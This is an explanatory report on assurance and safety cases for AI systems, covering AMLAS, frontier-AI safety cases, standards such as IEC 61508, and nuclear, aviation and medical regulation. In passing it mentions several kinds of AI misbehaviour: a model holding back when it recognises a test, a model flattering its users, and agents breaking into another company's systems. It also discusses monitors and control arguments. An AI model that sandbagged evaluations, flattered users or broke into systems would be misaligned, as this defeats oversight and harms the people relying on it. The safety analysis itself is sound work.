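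By convention the government has two months to reply to a committee's report. Before this report appeared, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, had told the committee only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles: people must keep control of AI at every level, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, and AI should serve good ends. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) and welcomed the principles as an echo of the committee's report.

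The principles do address some of the gaps, notably those on verification and incidents, but none specifies a level of risk. Experts working inside a company under the third principle could confirm that it had followed its own policy, but they would have no public standard for judging whether the policy allowed too much risk. Burnham also quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, which warned that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute said it was highly uncertain about this and, in the passages he read out, gave no probability. Starr's experts were supposed to give politicians an estimate, but they may not have one for the gravest risks from AI.

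A British threshold would have limited reach, since the committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Some people would therefore set the most important limits internationally. At the 2025 Athens Roundtable, one in a series of meetings on AI policy, participants discussed how diplomats might establish "red line" thresholds that are measurable and enforceable, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026). Countries that tolerate different levels of risk on their roads and in their factories are unlikely to agree on a general limit for AI. But they might agree on a short list of things that no system may do, such as copying itself to other computers without permission. Inspectors could test for these without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

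## Can an assurance case show that an AI system is safe?

If inspectors tested whether a model can copy itself to other computers, somebody would still have to decide what the results prove. Engineers in older industries make such decisions with the help of an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that the system is safe. A good safety case can justify putting a narrow AI tool into service, but the British government's testers said in 2025 that they could not yet write a complete one for frontier AI.

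### How a case fits together

The waterworks managers might claim that the maintenance assistant will not draft an order to isolate a pump when the live reading is out of date. Their evidence is the 300 tests it passed. Their argument is that the tests support the claim because they cover every pump and every way a reading can go stale, and because staff tested the same version that is in service. The context limits the claim to one plant, listed equipment and times when a supervisor is on duty. The managers also record doubts. If staff made the 300 tests by writing only 30 scenarios and varying the names, a reviewer should record that as a doubt about the claim, and the managers must either answer it or openly accept the remaining risk.

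People easily leave out the argument because a large set of test results looks convincing without one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York, quotes a standard definition under which the case must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Test results alone can't show this because they record only what happened during the tests.

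Engineers often draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. A reader can pick any claim and follow the lines down to see what supports it. By 2014, the safety cases for about three-quarters of British military aircraft included Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a widely used way of drawing these trees. The case takes its list of hazards from a hazard analysis. Engineers are supposed to start the case when they start designing the system and keep revising it until the system goes out of use.

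### From reactors to the Nimrod

Britain formally introduced the safety case in its nuclear industry in 1965, eight years after a reactor fire at Windscale released radioactive material over the surrounding countryside. The approach suited plants that differed from one another, because an inspector cannot write a rule for every valve in a new kind of reactor. Instead, the regulator sets a goal, and the operator, which knows the plant best, has to argue that it has met the goal.

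The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, the night shift on this North Sea platform started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 men died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that operators submit a safety case to the regulator for every offshore installation. The government required this by law in 1992, and the railways followed two years later. The method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

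A safety case can also be nearly worthless. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had written a safety case for the aircraft a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct, a danger that had been in the design for decades. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". Almost everyone involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the case as paperwork to confirm it.

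Engineers call this "paper safety". The Nimrod review is strong evidence that a safety case does little good when its writers and readers have already decided that the system is safe. It is weaker evidence against safety cases as a method, because anyone who counted the hazards still listed as open could have seen that the work was unfinished.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't, a pattern known as confirmation bias. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

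Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped to pioneer structured safety cases, largely accept this criticism. They name complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers in assurance, and propose a stricter kind of case called Assurance 2.0. A reviewer can attach a "defeater", a claim that expresses a doubt, to any point in the argument. Before finishing the case, its writers must refute each defeater with argument and evidence or accept it as a remaining risk. They keep the refuted defeaters on file so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can see the response. They can also start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it, or ask somebody to write a counter-case.

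Assurance 2.0 also requires the argument to have no logical gaps. Suppose the waterworks' managers show that the assistant is safe when it schedules routine servicing and when it schedules calibration. This proves that the assistant is safe in all its work only if it does nothing else, so the managers must also state and support the claim that these are its only tasks. The final conclusion should be "indefeasible", which means that nobody can think of any new information that would overturn it.

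This largely answers Leveson's objection, but its success depends on who writes the defeaters. A company that wants to launch a product could fill its case with easy doubts and refute them all. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want independent reviewers with different opinions. Even with such reviewers, the Nimrod's safety case would have needed somebody willing to object that thirty years of flying did not show the duct was safe, and a customer willing to wait while the objection was investigated.

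### A case for an X-ray classifier

In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for assuring the machine-learning part of a system. It has six stages, each with its own claim and evidence, and starts from the safety requirements that engineers have already worked out for the whole system.

A hypothetical emergency department takes chest X-rays faster than its radiologists can read them. The hospital buys software that sorts the X-rays into an urgent queue and a routine one. Radiologists read the urgent queue first and the routine queue within eight hours. The main hazard is that a patient with a collapsed lung waits too long, so the hospital requires the software to send no more than 5% of X-rays that show a collapsed lung to the routine queue. The figures are invented, but the example follows the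 stages of AMLAS.

| Stage | What the hospital has to argue | Its evidence | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | It has described the classifier's job and setting correctly | Hazard analysis; staff rotas | Strong, provided that radiologists really do finish the routine queue in eight hours |
| Requirements | A 5% miss rate keeps patients safe enough | Doctors' judgement about how long a patient can wait | Moderate |
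| Data | The images resemble the hospital's own patients and machines | Counts by age, sex and machine; two radiologists' labels for each image | Strong for common cases, weak for rare ones |
| Learning | The developers trained the model sensibly | Training records; the developers' own tests | Weak alone, because they adjusted the model until it passed |
| Verification | The model meets the requirement on images its developers have never seen | 8 misses in 400 collapsed lungs | Strong overall, but not for every group of patients |
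| Deployment | It goes on meeting the requirement in service | A log of its mistakes | None on the first day |

The verification result gives the hospital good evidence for the fixed machine but poor evidence for the portable one, which staff wheel to the beds of patients too ill to move. Across both machines, the classifier missed 8 of 400 X-rays, or 2%, and the true rate is below about 3.6% with 95% confidence. But only 40 of those X-rays came from the portable machine, and the classifier missed 3 of them, or 7.5%. With so few cases, the true rate for that machine could be as high as 18%. The hospital could collect more images from it, or send every portable X-ray to the urgent queue and leave the portable machine out of the claim.

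A reviewer looking for defeaters might ask whether the classifier has learned to recognise collapsed lungs or the tubes used to treat them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube shows up on later X-rays. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported in 2020 that a model trained on a large public collection of chest X-rays did much worse on collapsed lungs without a tube. Suppose 300 of the hospital's 400 test images show a tube, and the classifier found the collapsed lung in all of them. It would then have missed 8 of the 100 patients who had not yet been treated, which is 8% of the people it is meant to help. The average miss rate of 2% is accurate, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier works for those patients. To refute this defeater, the hospital would have to test the classifier on X-rays from untreated patients only, and this model would probably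 fail.

Unlike the waterworks, the hospital should discover each miss within hours, because a radiologist eventually reads every X-ray. If the department sees ten collapsed lungs a month, six months of data from its own patients, with no misses and no software updates, would put the miss rate below 5%.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to write an assurance case for advanced AI. The developer describes the AI together with the people and equipment around it, specifies the outcomes it must not cause, divides this larger system into parts, and assesses the risk from each part and then from all of them together. The developer's argument can rest on inability, control, trustworthiness or deference. Trustworthiness means that the system would not cause a catastrophe even if it could, and deference means relying on the judgment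 of AI advisers that people have reason to trust and that consider the system safe.

Inability is the easiest of these arguments to test, and the one the UK's AI Security Institute first developed in most detail. Its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from November 2024, showed how a developer could argue that a model has no offensive cyber capabilities, and the institute offered it for some of the systems then available. Such an argument stops holding when models improve. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI could not plausibly have used it for the model that ran them. An argument from control depends on how well the developer contains and monitors the model. An argument from deference relies on advisers to assess systems that people can no longer assess themselves, and it requires a further case that those advisers can be trusted.

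When the AI Security Institute announced its programme in August 2024, it said it was "not yet possible" to build full safety cases for models significantly more advanced than those of the day, whose risks might include loss of control. It planned instead to write sketches setting out the arguments and evidence it would expect for particular safety methods. In February 2025 it went further, saying of frontier systems in general that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". It did not know how to word the main claim, how to quantify its confidence in an argument, or how far test results would apply to new situations.

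In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues urged governments to encourage companies to write and share safety cases, to support outside reviewers, and to consider using the cases to check compliance with future rules. Even an incomplete case can be useful, because a reader can see which claims are unsupported.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the York researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan object to how AI developers and their allies have made assurance cases. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model, and most later work does the same. The York researchers reply that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design. Tests such as firing birds at an engine are one part of the evidence, and it is not enough that the test aircraft did not crash. They also criticise the institute's template for placing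 evidence directly under the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument in between. An argument is needed because a model may fail every test based on known software flaws and still find a new one.

They add that people justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their success in aviation and nuclear power. If AI developers borrow the name but not the methods, that success is no longer a reason to expect safety cases to work for AI.

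AI developers have a partial excuse for relying more on testing than aircraft designers do, since they do not specify a model's behaviour directly, as a designer specifies the shape of a wing. But they also make choices before any testing. For example, they can keep material on chemical or biological weapons out of the training data, or reject a design that would make the model's reasoning harder to follow. A safety case could record those choices and the reasons for them.

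One of the York criticisms seems to be mainly about a name. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers should read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. The York researchers object that the risk case was meant to replace the safety case, and that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities have considered and rejected it. Haddon-Cave did propose "risk case" as a new name for the safety case after the Nimrod inquiry, to make people think about risk instead of assuming safety. But Clymer and colleagues use the name for something different, which is close to the counter-case that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

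Developers have recently begun to write about training as well as deployment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its makers' intentions. OpenAI calls the full safety case "an aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, the company has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

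The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) gives a similar reason for starting earlier. AI has progressed faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and some risks now appear while a model is still in development. The institute wants to work out better practices with the companies rather than impose requirements on them.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, published in 2025 by Habli and colleagues at York, proposes an approach meant for AI of every kind, from X-ray classifiers to frontier models. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as fairness and privacy. An integrated case combines the social and technical parts of the argument, and a grounded one follows the long-established norms of safety engineering. AMLAS supplies the argument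 for a machine-learning component, while the wider case covers the people who use the system and where they use it. The researchers pay particular attention to dangerous behaviour that emerges from a model's more advanced abilities.

This is a better starting point for a hospital or a bank than Clymer and colleagues' framework, because most of the harm they could do would fall well short of a catastrophe. A developer whose model has no settled application would find it harder to use.

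### What each main claim means by safe

These cases have similar diagrams but are meant to prove different things. For comparison, the table includes the release rule from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. That rule applies to models whose abilities OpenAI rates as "High" in a dangerous area. The York entry comes from an outline case that Feakins, Habli and Morgan wrote to show what a better argument might look like.

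| Source | What the main claim amounts to | How much risk may remain |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray classifier, under AMLAS | The classifier meets the safety requirements for its part of the system | The hospital's limit, here a 5% miss rate |
| BIG argument | Using the system in its setting is acceptably safe, with other ethical concerns also weighed | Whatever the people affected and those responsible can justify |
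| Clymer and colleagues | The AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage | Whatever counts as "unlikely" |
| AI Security Institute's template | The model has no offensive cyber capabilities | None of this kind, if the claim is true |
| York outline case | The system "does not lead to catastrophic impact" | The risk that the responsible person accepts |
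| OpenAI's release rule | The associated risks are "sufficiently minimized" | OpenAI's leaders decide, with advice from staff and oversight by a board committee |

Only the first two are close to what engineers usually mean by safe, and the BIG argument extends that meaning. Under the claim Clymer and colleagues use, a model whose bad medical advice killed 500 people would not count as unsafe. They could fairly reply that other rules already deal with bad medical advice, and that a narrow claim is easier to argue and check. But the claim becomes misleading when somebody shortens it. A hospital manager would take "we have a safety case" to mean much more than "we have argued that this model will probably not kill thousands of people".

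The York researchers see another problem with a threshold this large. Training might give a model a slightly wrong goal, so that it flatters its users. The researchers ask whether this flaw becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches billions of dollars. In ordinary engineering, the flaw would be a hazard from the start, and the size of the harm would affect only how urgently engineers dealt with it.

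If the severity of extinction is infinite, even a tiny chance of it is an infinite risk, so no model that posed one could pass. The British ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, which the York researchers suggest using, doesn't solve this problem, because no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite risk. HSE also applies ALARP only to risks below an upper limit, and nobody has set that limit for extinction.

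### How well the engineering standard survives

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a finished assurance case should state how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that answer. For example, an aircraft maker might claim with 95% confidence that a critical failure will happen less than once in a billion hours. A case for the X-ray classifier could support a modest claim of this form, but a case for a frontier model cannot yet support a demanding one, for two separate reasons.

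A general-purpose model has no settled use, which leaves much of the hazard analysis to the companies that build products on it. Engineers also cannot check learned behaviour against a written design, so they have to rely on random tests, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and similar methods, which Bloomfield and Rushby say "deliver very low confidence".

Their way of weighing evidence helps to explain why. They ask how much a result adds to what people already believed, and whether it would also fit the opposite claim. Suppose that reviewers think there is a 50% chance that a model is unable to help with a serious cyber-attack. The model then fails every task in a test. A model without the ability would fail 95% of the time. But a model with the ability might fail too, because the testers gave it poor tools or because it recognised the test and held back. If that would happen 40% of the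 time, then

$$P(\text{unable} \mid \text{failed}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.40} \approx 0.70.$$

The reviewers' confidence has risen only from 50% to 70%. If the testers could show that a capable model would fail the test 5% of the time, the same result would raise it to 95%. So the testers would do better to find out how often a capable model fails the test than to add more tasks like those already in it.

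Doubts about individual claims also accumulate. If a case depends on ten claims and reviewers are 95% sure of each, they can be only 50% sure of the conclusion in the worst case, where the doubts add up. To be 95% sure of the conclusion even then, they would need to be 99.5% sure of every claim, and real cases often depend on far more than ten.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a gap between "something measured" and "something useful". At the hospital, the measured result was 8 misses in 400, and the useful claim was that the classifier would miss fewer than 5% of its patients. Sampling theory connects the two if the test images resemble the patients' images. For a frontier model, the measured result might be that it failed 50 hacking tasks, and the useful claim might be that it will not help criminals attack a power grid. There is no accepted theory for inferring that claim from that result.

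When engineers have little confidence in a component, they rely on the design of the system around it. The interlock at the waterworks is what Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard, a simple device that checks the work of a complicated one. Engineers can examine the interlock thoroughly, so the assurance case can depend mostly on it and very little on the assistant. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of such guards in the company and national safety frameworks they had examined by 2025. The usual remedy was to adjust the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding the henhouse.

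The best arguments of this sort involve no probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of people's fear that a nuclear power station might explode like an atomic bomb. An engineer who shows that the core does not contain enough of the right material has a much stronger argument than one who calculates that such an explosion is very unlikely. The hospital can make a similar but more modest argument. Its software can change the order of the X-rays but cannot remove one, so no error in the classifier can cause an X-ray to go unread. Developers of general-purpose models can make few arguments like this, because they sell the model's ability to do many things.

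The standard therefore still holds for a particular use of AI, and it may hold for a frontier model inside a well-designed system. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers and governments work through the full engineering process for some representative uses, including ordinary ones, to see which assurance methods are good enough. Developers could then work out which general claims about a model would most help the companies that build on it. For example, a hospital writing its own safety case might be able to use a well-supported claim about how often a model invents a drug dose.

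Frequent changes to an AI system also make its assurance case hard to maintain. Military engineers go on reassessing a system until they retire it. The York researchers therefore question whether the British military's rules allow testing to stop once there is one convincing safety case, as some AI researchers have taken them to mean. A developer that changes its model every month would have to revise the case just as often. The Pentagon's research agency has sponsored several projects to automate some of this work, and Bloomfield and Rushby, who worked on one of them, think much more automation is possible. A tool can find every claim that depends on an outdated test, but a sceptical person still needs time to decide whether the new test is good enough.

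The strength required of the case also depends on the decision it supports. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much harm a bad decision would do before anyone noticed, and whether people could then recover. A hospital that had misjudged its classifier could switch it off and go back to reading X-rays in the order they arrived. A company could withdraw a model running on its own computers, though perhaps not before somebody had misused it. It could not recall a model whose weights it had published. Evidence that justifies a trial in one hospital department could therefore be far too weak to justify publishing a model's weights.

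## What do standards and regulators require before AI enters service?

A regulator usually has to agree before AI can help run a nuclear plant, help fly an aircraft or be sold as a medical device, whereas a hospital can sometimes decide for itself whether its evidence justifies a trial. Regulators and applicants both need written requirements to work from. The bodies that write these requirements started from their rules for conventional software. They have found few ways to show that a learned model is reliable, so they mostly limit what it may do and ask for better-understood equipment around it.

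### AI in the functional safety standards

The current edition of IEC 61508, the series that sets safety integrity levels (SILs), dates from 2010 and does not recommend using AI to correct faults above SIL 1, the lowest of the four levels. This entry is one row in a table of software design techniques, labelled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an undated blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, reads it too broadly, as applying to all AI. The post also acknowledges that, in another volume, the IEC writes that AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way".

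The rest of the standard is a bigger obstacle than that row. As Ladkin argues in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), its techniques do not handle "black box" software, whose inner workings nobody can analyse. One technique is to run every branch of a program at least once. In conventional software for a chlorine pump, one branch might deal with a low reading and another with a missing one, so testers could see if they had skipped either. A neural network typically has no such branches. It does much the same arithmetic whatever the input, so a single test can run nearly all the code and show almost nothing about how the network will handle the next input.

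ISO/IEC reviewed each of the standard's software techniques in a technical report, TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They judged many of the techniques usable for AI. However, coding rules suit the ordinary code that runs a model and are very difficult to apply to the model itself. ISO/IEC also gave an example of how to classify AI by its role. The last column below gives illustrations.

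| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions inside a safety system | Decides when to shut down a chemical reactor |
| A2 | Works inside a safety system without making such decisions | Diagnoses a worn sensor in the shutdown system |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers to develop a safety system | Writes or checks its code |
| C | Has no part in a safety function but can affect one indirectly | Adjusts the reactor's output, and so how often the pressure runs high |
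| D | Cannot affect a safety function, because engineers have separated the two | Drafts the staff newsletter on an isolated computer |

A separate scale describes how well engineers can assure the technology. Existing standards are enough for Class I technology. Class II needs extra methods, which engineers can identify. ISO/IEC knew of no suitable methods for Class III in 2024, and the scheme allows Class III technology only at level D. Deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III.

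Level C includes AI that a designer might think harmless. For example, software that optimises the reactor could cause high pressure more often, and the shutdown system, though unchanged, would then need a higher SIL.

The maintenance assistant at the waterworks would also be at level C, and its language model is probably in Class III. The managers would have to move it to level D by barring it from any order that affects chlorine dosing, the outlet valve or the sensors that control them. An interlock alone would not be enough, because bad orders would still place demands on it.

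Ladkin objects that ISO/IEC's picture of AI is too narrow. TR 5469 treats the model as something a conventional algorithm queries, for example to get a prediction. But in the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network in its control system, to help the pilot keep control if some control surfaces stopped working. Such an adaptive controller produces commands, not predictions, and may keep learning in flight, so the report's analysis does not directly apply to it. TR 5469 is only guidance, but Ladkin points out that courts treat such documents as a sign of how the profession thinks things should be done.

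The next edition of IEC 61508 is due to cover AI more fully. A draft of its first part applies the standard to Class I software, and to Class II software with extra requirements from a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft does not extend the standard to Class III software in this way, though engineers could still assign integrity levels to the hardware that runs it. According to notices from the German and British standards bodies, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the specification's first part contains requirements and the second contains guidance. The third part contains examples.

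The IEC's software volume reached the final approval stage in June 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. Voting on a committee draft of the examples closed only in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Developers of Class II systems could therefore get the new edition before the full specification it relies on.

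### Cars, trains and machines

Carmakers have also had to deal with cars that can be dangerous when nothing in them has broken. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers faults. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", including the limits of what a working system can do. In the Williston crash, for example, the Tesla's system was not designed to identify a lorry crossing its path. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. A draft included a chapter on how to apply ISO 26262 to AI and connect that work with safety work on the whole vehicle.

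UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, first appeared in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must cover, but leaves the developer to work out the arguments. According to its preface, conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle. The list makes it harder to forget a hazard, but a developer could address every item with a poor argument, so a capable reviewer still needs to assess the case.

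Other committees have addressed easier cases. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021) covers machine learning only where designers have confined it to specific limits. The committee drafting an amendment to *Railway Applications*, a railway software standard, plans to acknowledge AI's potential in areas that are not critical to safety. It also plans to state that the standard's table of design techniques, which has a row for AI, does not strictly apply to support tools.

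### What AI does to a nuclear safety argument

Nuclear power offers an example of a regulator trying to turn these general schemes into decisions. In March 2026 Adelard, a London consultancy, completed two reports advising ONR, the British nuclear regulator. The reports are not ONR policy.

ONR already expects two kinds of evidence for a computer-based safety system. The site's operator must show "production excellence", meaning good practice at every stage from specification to commissioning, and an independent and thorough assessment must examine whether the system is fit for its purpose. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) finds that AI weakens both. Developers have not agreed on what counts as good practice for AI, and following it would not remove errors from a learned model the way it does from a conventional program. Independent assessors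 can prove that the surrounding code will not crash, but they can do little with the trained model except test it from the outside.

Adelard traces the difficulty to several properties of AI:

- **No complete specification.** If engineers could state the right output for every input, they could probably write a conventional program to produce it. In practice the training data serves as the specification, and it may not match what the designers meant.
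- **Gaps between tests.** A small change in the input can change the output sharply, so good results on two similar images do not establish what the model will do with a third one between them.
- **Unpredictable repairs.** Retraining a model to correct one error alters its behaviour on every input and will probably introduce new errors.
- **Unclear failures.** A model that reaches its goal by an unusual route may appear to be going wrong, while a plausible wrong answer may appear correct.
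- **Misplaced trust.** Operators who have seen a model do well on easy cases may rely on it in hard ones. After many false alarms they may ignore a real one.

The consultancy Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software. AI could still have an important role in a British nuclear plant, because the legal test is whether the risk from the whole plant is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Adelard therefore recommends justifying the safety of the wider system, and sets out three claims that a company could make about the AI's failures.

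### Three ways to justify an unreliable component

The simplest safety claim a company can make is that the plant can tolerate anything the AI does. Suppose an AI adjusts the flow of cooling water, and a mechanical stop keeps the valve within a range where every setting is safe. Nobody then has to predict the AI's choices. However, as Adelard points out, the same claim would hold for a random number generator. The company must also show that the AI does the job better than a conventional controller, because otherwise there is no reason to accept even a small added risk.

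Alternatively, a company can claim that something else will prevent the harm. Adelard describes monitors for the AI's inputs, its internal state and its outputs, and doubts how far a company can rely on each:

- An input monitor has to recognise conditions the AI did not learn from. For a camera, this could mean judging whether a picture is well enough lit, which may itself require AI.
- A model's own confidence score is at best an approximation. A score of 99% doesn't mean that the answer is wrong 1 time in 100, and nobody should put it into a reliability calculation.
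- An output monitor can enforce a strict limit, but if the limit is too tight the AI loses the flexibility that made it worth buying.

The company might instead rely on an operator to step in. That works only if the operator can recognise the problem and has time to bring the system to a safe state. Adelard warns that companies often put people "in the loop" as a "liability sink", expecting them to correct errors they have no realistic way of noticing.

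Monitoring works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. If AI proposes 1,000 layouts for a radioactive waste store and 990 are bad, conventional software can test each one and keep the best. A 99% failure rate would be acceptable here if the checks are sound. At the other extreme, an AI that plans long sequences of actions may do harm before any monitor can tell what the plan will lead to.

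The remaining claim is that the AI adds some risk but removes more. In an invented example, ten workers sort waste in a contaminated building and each faces a 1 in 2,000 chance of death a year, so the expected toll is 0.005 deaths a year. An autonomous robot would keep them out of the building, but the risk of it puncturing a drum would add an expected 0.001 deaths a year. On balance, the robot would prevent an expected 0.004 deaths a year.

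The company would not need to know the robot's risk exactly, since any figure well below 0.005 would support the comparison. It would still have to show that the remaining risk was tolerable and that a remote-controlled machine would not do better at reasonable cost. The comparison is persuasive when the existing risk is large and well measured, but much weaker for a plant that is already very safe, where even a small error in the estimate of the AI's risk could reverse the result.

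### An order of admission

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) proposes admitting AI in stages, starting with the least dangerous uses.

| Stage | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | AI that has little or no direct effect on safety functions | Predicting when parts need maintenance; a chat assistant for system designers |
| Bounded risk | Safety-related AI that conventional equipment can monitor and limit | AI that can shut down equipment, with a conventional system as a backup |
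| Risk that is hard to bound | AI that is difficult to monitor, where failure has tolerable consequences | An autonomous system with a safe state, whose decisions a simpler set of rules can veto |
| Safety-critical | Constrained AI whose failure could have a significant effect on safety | Cases in which the company can show that the benefits justify the risk |

The consultants want researchers to work on all four stages at once, but want companies to put the simpler and less critical systems into service first. They also recommend developing methods for AI with limited control before attempting full autonomy.

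Adelard grades risk by combining a failure's effect on safety functions with how easy the failure is to detect. A failure with a minor effect is a low risk if monitors can detect it and a medium risk if they cannot. A failure with a significant effect is a medium risk if they can detect it and a high risk if they cannot. Risk grades usually combine severity with likelihood, but Adelard leaves out likelihood because it may be very hard to estimate for AI. The grades can help ONR decide which systems need the most scrutiny, but they cannot show that a risk is below a numerical limit such as HSE's.

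The waterworks example shows why the first stage needs care. The assistant's advice led a technician to remove the only working chlorine pump, even though maintenance sounds like a minimal risk and Adelard generally treats advice as a low one. Adelard also warns that advice can mislead operators about critical equipment, and requires a solid argument that failures of the AI will not interfere with safety. The managers could not have made that argument for the assistant as they first installed it. ONR would therefore have to judge each tool by what it can affect, not by whether its job is on a list of harmless examples.

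A gradual approach gives ONR and the industry time to learn how staff use AI and what goes wrong. It does not establish a failure rate for the AI used in later stages, because even a thousand good maintenance forecasts from one model are little evidence of how reliably a different model would shut down equipment.

Progress has been slow. Adelard reported its first route map in 2021, and in 2026 it judged that the industry was still early in the first of three phases, in which researchers identify the gaps. In the second phase, companies would get approval for their first low-integrity systems. In the third, they might be able to justify critical systems, such as AI in control rooms. Adelard allows three to ten years for the third phase but says the pace depends on how much the industry wants AI.

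### Aviation and medicine

Regulators in aviation and medicine approve different things from ONR, and they treat later changes differently.

| | British nuclear power, as Adelard proposes | Aviation | Medical devices in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator assesses | A system in its particular plant | A type of aircraft, engine or propeller, with its software | A device for a stated medical use |
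| Main evidence | Hazard analysis and a safety case for the whole system | Compliance with airworthiness rules, plus evidence about how the AI learned | For most AI devices, similarity in safety and effectiveness to a device already on sale |
| Later changes | A new impact analysis and extensive retesting | Approval of the changed design | A new application for significant changes, unless the regulator has approved a plan for them |

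2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains what the agency would expect of machine learning that assists a crew or works alongside it. The applicant has to define the operational design domain, show that the data represents it, and estimate how well the model will perform on data it has never seen. The agency calls this "learning assurance". It is meant to compensate for engineers no longer being able to trace each requirement to particular lines of code. The guidance covers only models that have finished learning before they enter service, so it would not cover a controller like the one in NASA's F-15 if that controller continued to learn in flight.

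Much of the industry's interest is in using AI on the ground rather than in flight. The Aerospace Technology Institute's *AI for Aerospace* (2026) describes AI that explores aircraft designs, detects defects and predicts failures. Engineers can analyse and physically test a design before anyone flies in it, whether or not they used AI to develop it. A defect that AI misses is harder to catch, because inspection is the step meant to find it.

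Medicine has gone much further in practice. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI. Its rules treat a device as safe when its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, provided that people use it as intended and with adequate warnings. A surgeon's laser can meet this standard even though it burns tissue. The standard resembles Adelard's claim that AI may remove more risk than it adds.

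Most AI medical devices reach the American market because the maker has shown that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. The maker of the X-ray classifier, for example, might compare it with an older program that also sorts X-rays by urgency. This is quick and gives the regulator a concrete benchmark, but small losses can add up over a series of such comparisons, as they can when each frontier model is compared with the one before it.

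The FDA lets a maker update a device without a new application if the changes follow a "predetermined change control plan" that the agency has already authorised. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test them and what effect they may have. For example, the classifier's maker could plan to retrain it on more X-rays from portable machines and release the new version only if it missed fewer than 5% of collapsed lungs. Because retraining can alter a model's behaviour on every input, a good plan would also require the maker to repeat the tests on X-rays from the fixed machine.

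### The same words with other meanings

These regulators can usually rely on their own definitions. Other public bodies have tried to write definitions that cover AI in general. The main ones are in the AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US standards agency NIST, the European Union's AI Act as adopted in 2024, and *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

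| Term | Meaning | Nearest engineering idea |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe", in NIST's framework | Does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment | Safety, but with no stated level of tolerable risk |
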